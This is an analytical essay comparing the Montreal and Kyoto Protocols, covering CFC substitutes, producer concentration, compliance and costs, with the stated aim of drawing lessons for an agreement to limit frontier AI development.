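# Substitutes, producers and national gain: the ozone and climate treaties compared, and what follows for an agreement limiting AI

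## The two treaties and the argument drawn from them

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's dangerous ultraviolet light. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of rich countries. Both treaties dealt with pollution that crosses every border. Montreal has nearly ended the use of the chemicals it covers. World emissions have kept rising since Kyoto, and the United States, then the largest emitter, never joined.

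Scholars have long asked why the ozone and climate treaties turned out so differently. A common answer is that substitutes for the ozone chemicals were cheap, that a few firms bore the costs, and that the United States stood to gain on net. This answer also offers a test for other agreements, including a possible agreement between states to stop, cap or slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Whether the test is sound depends on whether the answer fits the history.

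### How the two kinds of pollution work

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers once put into refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam and used to clean electronics. They barely react with anything, which made them safe to handle but also means that nothing near the ground breaks them down. They circulate for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). When the resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and free the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which can then destroy another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can repeat this cycle thousands of times. The damage is worst over Antarctica, because a ring of winter winds called the polar vortex traps very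 cold air, and clouds form in it whose particles turn inactive chlorine back into reactive forms. Scientists reported the resulting "ozone hole" in 1985. About 80 percent of the chlorine in today's stratosphere comes from human sources, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026).

Greenhouse gases work differently. Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which sends the energy back up as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide absorb part of that radiation and re-emit some of it downwards, so the surface warms until the planet loses as much energy as it receives. Most of the added carbon dioxide comes from burning coal, oil and gas, and much of it stays in the air for centuries. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, but the Kyoto negotiators left out every gas that the Montreal Protocol already controlled.

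### What each treaty required

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989. The original text covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. It capped each country's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Industrial countries had to freeze CFCs at their 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut them to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below it from mid-1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each step by ten years.

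The members then tightened these terms before they were obliged to. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries forward to 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. They have since extended the controls to nearly 100 chemicals, most recently through the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers a family of replacement refrigerants that warm the climate. A rival explanation of Montreal's success rests on two other provisions, limits on trade with countries outside the treaty and a Multilateral Fund that pays developing countries' extra costs.

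Kyoto grew out of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, in which rich countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. By 1995 few were on course. In Berlin that year, the convention's members agreed to negotiate binding targets for developed countries and, in the same decision, to add no new commitments for developing ones. According to *Climate Change and the Law* (Wold, Hunter and Powers, 2013), small island states initially proposed a 20% cut from 1990 levels by 2005, the European Union proposed 15% by 2010, and the United States proposed a return to 1990 levels by 2008–2012.

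The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in December 1997, set national emissions targets that averaged 5.2% below 1990 levels. Each country had to meet its own target as an average over the five years from 2008 to 2012. The targets were cuts of 8% for the European Union, 7% for the United States and 6% for Japan. Russia had to make no cut, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8% and Iceland by 10%. A country that emitted more than its target could make up the difference by buying allowances from another rich country or credits from projects that cut emissions in poorer ones. China and India had no limits.

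Kyoto's lack of binding limits for developing countries may have kept the United States out of the treaty, and it at least gave opponents their best argument. In July 1997, five months before Kyoto was adopted, the Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the country should not sign any climate agreement that bound rich countries without also binding developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed Kyoto anyway but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, citing the 95–0 vote as proof of a consensus against Kyoto, although the senators had voted on conditions for a treaty, not on Kyoto itself. Kyoto came into force in February 2005, after Russia ratified it.

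A second round of targets ran from 2013 to 2020. Wold and colleagues count 37 countries that accepted targets, including the European Union's 27 members, Australia, Switzerland and Norway. Japan, Russia and Canada accepted none. Governments were so slow to ratify the amendment setting these targets that it entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

### What happened afterwards

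Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office, reported in November 2026 that the treaty's members had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a joint scientific assessment every four years. The executive summary of the newest one is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The 2022 edition projected that, under current policies, the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) repeats those dates and adds that the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has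 since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

The ozone layer may recover later than projected. NASA now expects recovery over the Antarctic in the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), an article in an Indian environmental magazine, describes research suggesting that rising emissions of feedstock chemicals, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. These feedstocks are ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as raw material for other products, and the Montreal Protocol exempts them on the assumption that little escapes.

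The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was among the weakest in more than two decades, with an ozone shortfall that peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and notes that ozone inside the vortex stayed above the levels of the worst years, in the early 2000s.

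By contrast, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose from roughly 24 billion tonnes in 1997 to a record 38.1 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*, a news report on a review by three international research networks. According to the review, countries' latest pledges imply a 12% fall in global emissions between 2019 and 2035, while holding warming to 1.5°C would require a fall of about 55%. Countries made those pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement, Kyoto's successor in practice, which lets each country set its own target and imposes no penalty for missing it.

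The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, President Biden rejoined within months, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. That same month President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 framework convention, which a country can leave one year after it gives formal notice. His predecessors declined Kyoto but stayed in the convention, so this is a larger break than the one in 2001. The United States has continued to support the Montreal Protocol under both parties, and the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022 with more than 20 Republican votes.

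### In what sense Kyoto failed

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), one of the fullest comparisons of the two treaties, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that numerous countries were failing to meet their Kyoto obligations and that widespread non-compliance was likely. He was extrapolating only from rising emissions in many of the countries concerned, because the targets applied to the years 2008 to 2012, which had not begun.

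The forecast was wrong. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, examined the final accounts, which became available at the end of 2015. All 36 countries that took full part complied. Nine emitted more than their targets allowed, but covered the excess with allowances and credits, as the rules permitted. Together, the 36 emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year less than their combined limit.

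Very little of that margin came from climate policy. Shishlov and colleagues attribute about 2.2 billion tonnes of it to "hot air", the term for allowances that a country holds without having done anything to earn them. Kyoto measured targets from 1990, and soon afterwards the economies of Russia, Ukraine and much of eastern Europe collapsed, which cut their emissions. When Russia promised to stay at or below its 1990 level, its emissions had already fallen below it.

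The compliance record also looks better because it leaves out two countries. The United States had a target of 7% below 1990 levels but was never bound by it. Canada was far above its target when it announced in December 2011 that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could find it in breach. Full compliance among the remaining countries is easier to achieve when those with the most to lose can leave.

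So Kyoto's members kept their promises, but the promises covered too little. Compliance means that a country did what it had agreed to do. A treaty's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A treaty can have perfect compliance and almost no effect if it asks for little or leaves out the places where the harm is growing. Kyoto surely had some effect. The European Union built its carbon market partly to meet its Kyoto target, and in December 2025 its legislators agreed on a binding goal of emissions 90% below 1990 levels by 2040. It is hard to say how much of this Kyoto caused, since the EU had asked for more than Kyoto's terms from the start.

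The distinction applies to Montreal too, though people apply it there less often. Sunstein notes that many countries cut CFCs on their own initiative, and that for the United States the required cuts were worth making whatever anyone else did. Montreal's excellent compliance record therefore partly reflects cuts that countries wanted to make anyway. The case that the treaty itself mattered rests more on what came later, when its members moved from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out and nearly every developing country joined.

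Sunstein's forecast failed, but his wider theory still holds in an altered form. He expected governments that saw Kyoto as a bad bargain to join and then cheat. Instead, they mostly avoided the bargain. The United States stayed out, Canada left, and Russia joined on terms that cost it nothing.

### Public goods, free riding and the prisoner's dilemma

An intact ozone layer and a stable climate are both public goods, meaning that nobody can be excluded from enjoying them and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Public goods invite free riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' restraint without restraining itself. The strength of this temptation depends on what a country gains and loses by restraining itself, as a simple example with two countries shows.

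Suppose two countries can each make one cut in pollution, at a cost of 3 to the country that makes it. Every cut, whoever makes it, is worth *b* to each country, because both breathe the same air. A country that cuts alone ends up with *b* − 3. If both cut, each ends up with 2*b* − 3. If neither does, both get 0.

| Worth of one cut to each country (*b*) | Result for a country that cuts alone | Result for each if both cut | What a self-interested country does |
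|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2 | +7 | Cuts, whatever the other does |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | Holds back, though both would gain from a deal |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | Holds back, and would refuse a deal |

The middle row is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other country cuts, a country gets 2 by not cutting and 1 by cutting. If the other country does not cut, it gets 0 by not cutting and −1 by cutting. Not cutting is better in both cases, so neither country cuts and both get 0. With an agreement they could both trust, both would cut and get 1 each. With *n* identical countries and a cost of *c*, the dilemma exists whenever *b* is smaller than *c* but *n* times *b* is larger than *c*. If *b* is larger than *c*, countries cut without a treaty, and if *n* times *b* is smaller than *c*, no treaty is worth having.

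Leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places or forms that the agreement does not cover, can push a problem from the middle row down to the bottom one. Suppose a third country stays outside the deal, and its factories add four tonnes for every ten that the two members cut. Each cut is now worth only 60% of 2, or 1.2, to each member. If both cut, each gets 2.4 − 3 = −0.6, so the agreement leaves both worse off. In this example, the gain from the agreement disappears once a quarter of each cut leaks away. The Senate had a similar concern in 1997, when its resolution listed trade disadvantages and job losses among the dangers of a treaty that left developing countries out.

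Sunstein argues that neither treaty was a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. Montreal belongs in the top row, because the country stood to gain even by acting alone. Kyoto, on the estimates that prominent economists gave at the time, belongs in the bottom row, because the country stood to lose even if every party complied. He thinks climate change itself may well be a true prisoner's dilemma for the world, and that a better treaty, which included developing countries and allowed global emissions trading, would serve the world's interest. He does not vouch for the estimates, since his explanation depends on what officials believed. He notes that some studies from the Clinton years found that Kyoto would cost little, but that few people accepted them, even inside the executive branch.

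### The argument in steps

Sunstein bases his argument almost entirely on the United States' calculation of its own costs and benefits. The version people usually apply to other treaties also draws on the chemical industry, and it runs as follows.

1. Substitutes for CFCs, meaning products or processes that gave users most of the same benefit without the hazard, were cheap, so the abatement cost (what it costs to cut a harmful activity by a given amount) was low.
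2. A few firms in a few countries made most of the world's CFCs, so the costs fell on a small group that governments could bargain with, and some of those firms could expect to sell the substitutes.
3. The United States, the most important country in the negotiations, expected a net gain from the treaty, and expected one even from cutting alone.
4. None of this held for greenhouse gases in 1997. Fossil fuels had no cheap replacement at scale, the costs fell on almost every producer and consumer of energy, and American officials expected a net loss.
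5. In other respects that bear on cooperation, the two problems were alike.
6. Therefore cheap substitutes, few producers and an American net gain explain why Montreal succeeded and Kyoto did not.
7. Therefore a new agreement to limit a hazardous technology is likely to succeed where these conditions hold and to fail where they do not.

Step 5 is easy to overlook, but the conclusion in step 6 depends on it, because comparing two cases can identify a cause only if the cases match in everything else that matters. Sunstein supports step 5 by listing similarities between the two problems. Fairly recent science brought both dangers to public notice. Both come from emissions by many nations, and the gases last so long that the damage is slow to undo. No country can solve either problem alone. In both, rich countries did most of the early harm, future generations face more of the risk, and the United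 States is a crucial actor.

The list leaves out the terms of the treaties. Montreal restricted trade with non-members and, from 1990, provided money for poorer members. Kyoto had no such trade rules and put no limits on the countries whose emissions were growing fastest. Scott Barrett, an economist whose work Sunstein credits throughout, compared the same two treaties in 1999 and reached largely similar conclusions, but he gave more weight to enforcement and leakage. If Barrett has the emphasis right, step 5 is false as written.

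The three conditions also affect one another. A cheap substitute lowers the cost of the cuts to the United States and so increases its net gain. A producer that expects to profit from the substitute has less reason to lobby against the treaty, and may bring the substitute to market sooner. It therefore matters when substitutes became cheap. If the price fell only after governments had agreed to the cuts, the fall would be partly a result of the treaty and could not explain the agreement as fully as step 1 claims.

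## Were substitutes for CFCs cheap, and when did they become so?

A substitute for CFCs counts as cheap if it gives users the same service with less hazard, and if the extra cost stays low at the size of cut that governments require. Users give up a chemical first where doing so is easy, so a substitute can be cheap for the first fifth of a cut and unavailable for the rest. Economists show this with a marginal abatement cost curve, which plots the cost of each further unit of reduction against the reductions already made. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023) describes the curve for CFCs in 1987 as low and flat over a large range, then steeper and much more uncertain.

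The price of the chemical is a poor guide to the cost of replacing it. In the mid-1980s the substitutes looked likely to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common CFCs. That estimate comes from *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont, the American company that was the world's largest CFC producer at the time. But a refrigerator holds only a little refrigerant, so its cost would rise by a much smaller proportion. If a chemical makes up a share *s* of a product's cost, and the replacement costs *r* times as much, the product's cost rises by *s*(*r* − 1). For example, with a share of 0.5% and a tenfold price, the rise is 4.5%. The formula leaves out the cost of redesigning the product and refitting the factory, which in some uses was the larger problem.

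### What replaced CFCs in each use

CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans, because a propellant only has to push out the contents, and pump-action sprays and chlorine-free propellants did that without much new research. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and other large consumer companies followed. The United States banned CFC propellants from 1978, as did Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries. Dugoua considers that these moves cost essentially nothing.

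CFCs were harder to replace in other uses than in spray cans. A company could switch propellants by filling its next batch of cans differently, but refrigerators and car air conditioners are sealed machines that engineers design around one gas. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting the remaining uses in 1980, industry blocked the proposal. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the reduction in CFC use from the spray-can ban.

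A refrigerant has to evaporate and condense repeatedly at suitable temperatures without corroding the machine or poisoning anyone nearby. Chemists therefore looked for molecules similar to CFCs but with less chlorine. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. These belong to the two families that replaced CFCs, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Carmakers chose another HFC, HFC-134a, and were moving to it rapidly by 1997. They and the refrigerator makers had to adapt compressors and other parts, which Maxwell and Briscoe judge to have been manageable because the change came in stages. Billions of dollars' worth of older equipment still ran on CFCs, and DuPont expected recycled CFCs to meet much of the need for servicing it.

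Foam makers used CFCs to blow bubbles in plastic. Some switched to gases outside the CFC family altogether. Makers of fast-food containers and grocery packaging could use HCFC-22, which chemical companies already produced on a large scale and American regulators approved for that purpose in 1988. CFC use in foam and spray cans fell faster than DuPont had expected.

Electronics firms washed circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113. DuPont planned to sell them a direct replacement, but they did not wait for it. Some switched to water-based cleaning, and others changed the manufacturing process so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. An environmental manager at one large firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall", so the firm preferred to move at its own pace. The change was quick but it did cost money, and CFC-113 is the one major CFC for which a pre-treaty forecast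 slightly underestimated the cost of cuts.

Halons, the gases used to fight fires, looked like the worst case. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the cost study for the American rules implementing the treaty, estimated that halving CFC use would cost $13 billion through 2075, in 1985 dollars, and that even freezing halons at their 1986 level would add $8 billion. Yet industrial countries ended halon production at the start of 1994, two years before they ended CFC production. Fire systems release their gas only in a fire, a test or a leak, so users could rely on recycled stocks for years while new buildings switched to water, carbon dioxide and other gases. Aircraft have been among the hardest uses to convert.

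The replacements had hazards of their own. HCFCs still contain chlorine, although HCFC-123, one of DuPont's candidates, had less than 2% of the ozone-depleting power of CFC-12. In 1990 Congress set an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute at the time. HFCs contain no chlorine, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a causes more than a thousand times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide, though several times less than a tonne of the CFC-12 it replaced. Because of this warming, governments later agreed in the Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs too. Regulators at the time also worried that the substitutes might be toxic. GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone*, a report by the audit office of Congress, described EPA as relying mainly on its own staff's reading of the available toxicity data and on the voluntary cooperation of producers.

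### HFC-134a and the order of events

DuPont identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement for its CFCs in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*. The article argues that technical progress made political action possible, noting that DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives immediately before and after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein similarly wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, so a treaty largely suited them.

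Around 1981 the CFC producers stopped their research on substitutes, because they estimated that these would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. DuPont's scientists had found several candidates, but each proved too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while CFCs were still on sale. Regulation was also becoming less likely, because the new Reagan administration disliked environmental rules and the National Academy of Sciences had lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. Then in 1985 scientists reported the ozone hole. In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits, and the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years.

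DuPont returned to substitutes in 1986 because it now expected limits on CFCs, which would create customers for a more expensive product. Price does not explain the decision. On Maxwell and Briscoe's figures, the substitutes were going to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, which is no better than the estimate that had ended the research in 1981. The two figures come from different accounts and may not measure quite the same thing, but neither suggests that substitutes became cheaper between those years. The first round of research also followed a threat of regulation. According to C2ES (2015), an American climate policy institute, companies developed and patented HFC processes in response to the 1974 warning that CFCs could destroy ozone. Within a year of that warning, a dozen American states had bills before them to regulate CFCs.

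But some of the substitutes were known before the treaty. Chemists had made some of these molecules in the 1930s, and by 1986 the producers knew which chemical families to search and roughly how long the work would take. The promise of substitutes strengthened the case for a phase-out. The political scientist Karen Litfin called the problem a "chicken-and-egg situation", because nobody would develop substitutes without regulation, and many officials thought regulation impossible without at least the promise of substitutes.

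European producers suspected in 1986 that DuPont was hiding a breakthrough, but Dugoua's study suggests otherwise. She took 14 molecules that experts had named as the best candidates and counted how often American patents and scientific articles mentioned them each year. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, the signing of the Montreal Protocol in 1987 would have given them a strong reason to patent at once, and the count should have jumped and then dropped back. Instead it was low and flat until 1987 and then climbed steadily, with the average molecule appearing in almost 30 more patents a year than before. Secrecy would also have been risky, since several firms were working on similar chemistry and any of them could have patented first.

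A rise after 1987 could have other causes, such as a general boom in chemical research, so Dugoua compared the 14 molecules with a group of industrial air pollutants that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone. Relative to that group, patents rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%, and the rise became statistically clear in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles. A second method, which uses a weighted mix of the pollutants as the comparison, gave smaller increases of 135% for patents and 180% for articles. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both methods give a large one.

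The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the treaty from that of the ozone science that arrived at almost the same time. In March 1988 an expert panel tied CFCs to the ozone hole and reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. That news would not have affected research on the comparison group, air pollutants unrelated to ozone, so the comparison does not remove its effect. Dugoua checked whether worried consumers drove the research and found that patents rose about as much for molecules never used in consumer appliances. That makes consumer pressure an unlikely cause, but companies may also have read the science as a sign of stricter rules to come. It is safest to conclude that the expectation of binding limits drove the research, and that the treaty was the largest but not the only source of that expectation.

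### Technology forcing and the assessment panels

Technology forcing means setting a rule that firms cannot yet meet at an acceptable cost, so that they have to develop the means. The risk is that they fail to do so. Regulators also depend on the industry to tell them what is possible, and the industry has good reason to be pessimistic. This stalled limits on CFCs for a decade before 1987. Two 1979 studies, by the Rand Corporation, a research institute, and the National Academy of Sciences, drew on industry surveys and interviews. Rand concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and the Academy put the maximum at 50%.

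Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much of the credit for breaking this deadlock to the panels of technical experts that the Montreal Protocol set up, as does his shorter article *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* in Issues in Science and Technology. The organisers of the technology panel, which started work late in 1988, decided that companies had the knowledge they needed. They formed a working group for each major use and filled the groups mostly with engineers from firms that used the chemicals. They kept out the CFC producers, whom negotiators distrusted after years of obstruction, until 1990.

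Companies sent good people because they needed the answers themselves, with a 50% cut already in the treaty and tighter limits looking likely. In the groups, engineers from rival firms could work on a shared problem with protection from antitrust law, and no single company could have gathered as much expertise. Makers of alternatives wanted a fast change and the firms that would pay for it did not, so each side had a motive, as well as the knowledge, to challenge the other's exaggerations. Parson reports that the panel repeatedly found that cuts could go further and faster than people had believed, and that these judgments usually proved accurate or slightly too cautious. By July 1989 UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), which combined the findings of the treaty's expert panels, included a complete CFC phase-out among the options for governments.

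The panels worked only because a binding limit came first. Parson notes that where participants believed they could still block new controls, serious experts stayed away and the reports were weak. The limits also depended on the industry. Dugoua thinks the 1987 target reflected what companies expected to achieve with enough research. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that corporate decisions about technology helped shape the rules, and that firms did not merely adapt to standards set by governments. A target far beyond what the industry could foresee would probably have met the resistance that stopped EPA in 1980.

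Dugoua describes the process as a ratchet. A modest but binding cut makes firms do research, the research lowers the expected cost of the next cut, and governments can then agree to more. In the earlier two-country example, a cut costs the country making it 3 and brings each country a benefit of 1, so a treaty is not worthwhile. If research under a first agreement lowers the cost to 1.5, each country gains 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 when both cut, so a treaty becomes worthwhile, although a country that cut alone would still lose 0.5. Most economic models of treaties take costs as fixed and therefore predict that governments will agree to little more than they would have done anyway. That prediction fits the terms of 1987 fairly well, but it fits the complete phase-out that followed much less well.

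### What the cuts were expected to cost, and what they cost

The Rand and Academy ceilings of 1979 were wrong by a wide margin. World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade of the treaty. Later forecasts were closer, and the errors were not all in the same direction.

| Forecast | How it compared with the later cost |
|---|---|
| Rand, May 1986 | Much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, slightly too low for CFC-113 |
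| EPA, August 1988, fast adoption of alternatives | Too low |
| EPA, August 1988, slow adoption of alternatives | About right for the cuts of 40–60% made by 1990 and 1991 |

These comparisons come from Hammitt's *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (2000) and from the summary of his earlier draft in Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999). Hammitt used the market price of CFCs to measure what the cuts actually cost. The government issued a limited number of permits and reduced it over time, so the price rose. If CFCs sold for $8 a kilogram, a firm that still bought them must have found its best alternative more expensive, and a firm that had just given them up must have found one for about $8. The price therefore tracks the cost of the last kilogram cut.

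Cutting the two main CFCs cost less than Rand expected before the treaty and more than EPA expected after it. Hammitt attributes part of EPA's error to the treaty members' later decision to speed up the phase-out, which forced firms to make cuts before the cheaper methods were ready. A deadline can lead firms to develop substitutes, but tightening it also makes users pay for substitutes that are not yet mature.

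Regulation sometimes costs more than forecast. Harrington and colleagues compared forecasts with results for 25 environmental and workplace rules, and found that the forecast of total cost was too high for 12 and too low for 6. Some of the forecasts were too high partly because the rules achieved less than planned, which made them cheaper but also less useful. For rules by the two main federal regulators in the sample, the forecast cost of each unit of reduction was too low about as often as it was too high. But unit costs were consistently below the forecast for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits.

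EPA's 1988 figures also show that the low cost depended on the size of the cut. On its lower estimates, moving from a 20% cut in CFCs to a 50% cut added only about $1 billion to the cost through 2075, while moving from 50% to 80% added about $9 billion. Eleven months after the treaty was signed, the agency still did not treat the new chemicals as ready. It was counting on recycling and conservation for the early cuts and on the new chemicals for the later ones, and it modelled what would happen if the chemicals came late. If industries were quick to recycle and conserve CFCs, a delay would hardly matter, because those measures were usually cheaper than the new chemicals. If industries were slow, a two-year delay would make even the 20% cut due in 1993 difficult.

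In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, Lieberman calls the costs of the phase-out substantial and says they continued for years. He has a point, since the phase-out cost billions of dollars, and owners of old equipment paid some of that through higher refrigerant prices. But the argument about the treaties requires only that the costs were thinly spread and low compared with the benefits, and the EPA and Hammitt figures are consistent with that.

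### Fossil fuels in 1997

Some cheap cuts in greenhouse gases existed in 1997 too. Engineering studies kept finding efficiency measures that would pay for themselves, though companies often left them undone, perhaps because the studies missed some of the costs. Further cuts were harder for greenhouse gases than for CFCs. CFCs served a handful of industrial purposes, while fossil fuels, as Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out, are used throughout energy, transport, farming, industry and heating. Nothing else offered the same energy in such a compact, portable form. Wind and solar power were intermittent, and nuclear power faced strong public opposition. Solar panels and batteries have since become far cheaper, but no company in 1997 was promising governments a replacement for coal or oil within five years.

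Under the formula for product cost, a rise in the price of an input matters much more for electricity than for refrigerators, because fuel is a large share of the cost of electricity from a gas-fired power station and refrigerant is a tiny share of the cost of a refrigerator. If fuel is 50% of the cost and its replacement costs twice as much, the electricity costs 50% more. Refrigerator buyers would barely have noticed a tenfold rise in the price of refrigerant, but the same rise in the price of fuel would have been unacceptable.

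Long-lived equipment made the difference larger. Power stations, buildings and steelworks last for decades, so a country that wants quick cuts has to scrap some of them early. Old refrigerators also lasted a long time, but they kept their gas and needed only an occasional top-up, which recycled CFCs could supply, whereas the fuel a power station burns can't be recycled.

Climate negotiators also had no equivalent of the technology panel to settle the dispute over what Kyoto would cost. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, used teams drawn mainly from universities and governments to assess ways of cutting emissions, and Parson found the results too broad to be of practical use. He thought panels like Montreal's could work for separate parts of the climate problem, especially in industries where a few dominant firms could all change together. He did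 not think governments could simply order emissions to zero, as they had with CFCs.

### Which version of the premise survives

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, substitutes for CFCs were cheap in spray cans and some foams, and recycling offered cheap savings. Substitutes were not cheap in refrigeration and car air conditioning, which together with insulating foam were where use was growing. Europe also had more cheap cuts available than the United States. European producers were still selling CFCs for spray cans, so European countries could make much of a 50% cut there. The United States had already made its spray-can cuts in 1978, so its remaining users faced more expensive cuts from the start.

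Governments and producers expected substitutes for CFCs to become cheap enough under a binding deadline. They had good reason to, because chemists already knew the candidate molecules, the leading producers said that they could deliver in about five years, and CFCs were a small part of the price of most products that used them. This expectation explains the record better than the claim that cheap substitutes already existed. In 1979, two careful studies indicated that most uses of CFCs had no cheap substitute. That was true of the products on sale, but it did not mean that a phase-out would fail. For a new agreement, it is therefore more useful to ask whether there is a known candidate that its makers expect to finish developing once they are sure of a market. CFCs had such substitutes in 1986, but coal and oil did not in 1997.

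## Few producers: who paid and who profited

Few companies made CFCs, and the same companies promised substitutes in 1986. Step 2 of the argument is that these firms bore the costs and that some of them expected to profit. The history supports the claim about profit fairly well, but most of the cost fell on other people.

### The CFC industry

Producer concentration is the share of output that the few largest firms or countries hold. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont owned more than half of American capacity for making CFCs in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's. Smith (1998) gives it half of the American market and 27% of the world market in 1985. DuPont was the only major producer with a strong position in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its main rivals were Allied-Signal in the United States, ICI in Britain, Atochem in France, Hoechst in Germany and Montefluos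 in Italy. After the treaty, thirteen companies from around the world began testing substitutes together.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares. DuPont's 50% share in the United States contributes 2,500 points to the national index, and US antitrust agencies now call any market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Its 27% world share contributes only 729 points to the global index. The national figure matters more here because CFCs cost a lot to ship relative to their price, so companies made them near their customers, and each government dealt mainly with one or two large domestic producers. Germany, for example, had only Hoechst and Solvay.

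CFCs were a small business for these firms. DuPont sold about $600 million of them a year in the mid-1980s, which was 2% of its revenue. Hoechst earned about 0.5% of its turnover from them. Margins were also thin. The 1978 American ban on CFC spray cans eliminated about a third of DuPont's CFC business and left American factories with far more capacity than they needed, so producers could not raise prices. Smith puts the after-tax operating income of DuPont's CFC business at 1.6% of sales for 1974–79 and 3% in the early 1980s. A 3% margin on sales of $600 million is $18 million a year.

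### Who paid for the phase-out

The producers' own losses look small beside the $13 billion that EPA expected a halving of American CFC use to cost. If DuPont had lost its $18 million a year from CFCs for twenty years and had nothing to sell instead, it would have lost $360 million. Doubling that to allow for the other American producers gives $720 million, less than 6% of EPA's total. This rough comparison ignores the factories that DuPont had to close or convert, and CFCs may have earned more by 1987 than they did a few years earlier. But even a loss several times larger would leave the producers paying a minority of the cost.

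The rest of the cost fell on the firms that used CFCs and on their customers. American factories made 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers in 1987, all of them with CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. A spokeswoman for the appliance makers said the change would be less of a problem if somebody could guarantee commercial quantities of a replacement. Congress had also just set new energy-efficiency rules for appliance makers. Car owners paid later, when they had old air conditioners serviced.

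Thousands of firms and many millions of households each paid a little, and Maxwell and Briscoe think this is one reason users resisted so weakly. Falkner adds that users were too varied to coordinate. They ranged from one-van repair businesses to multinational electronics companies, and most took no part in the ozone debate until after governments had signed the treaty.

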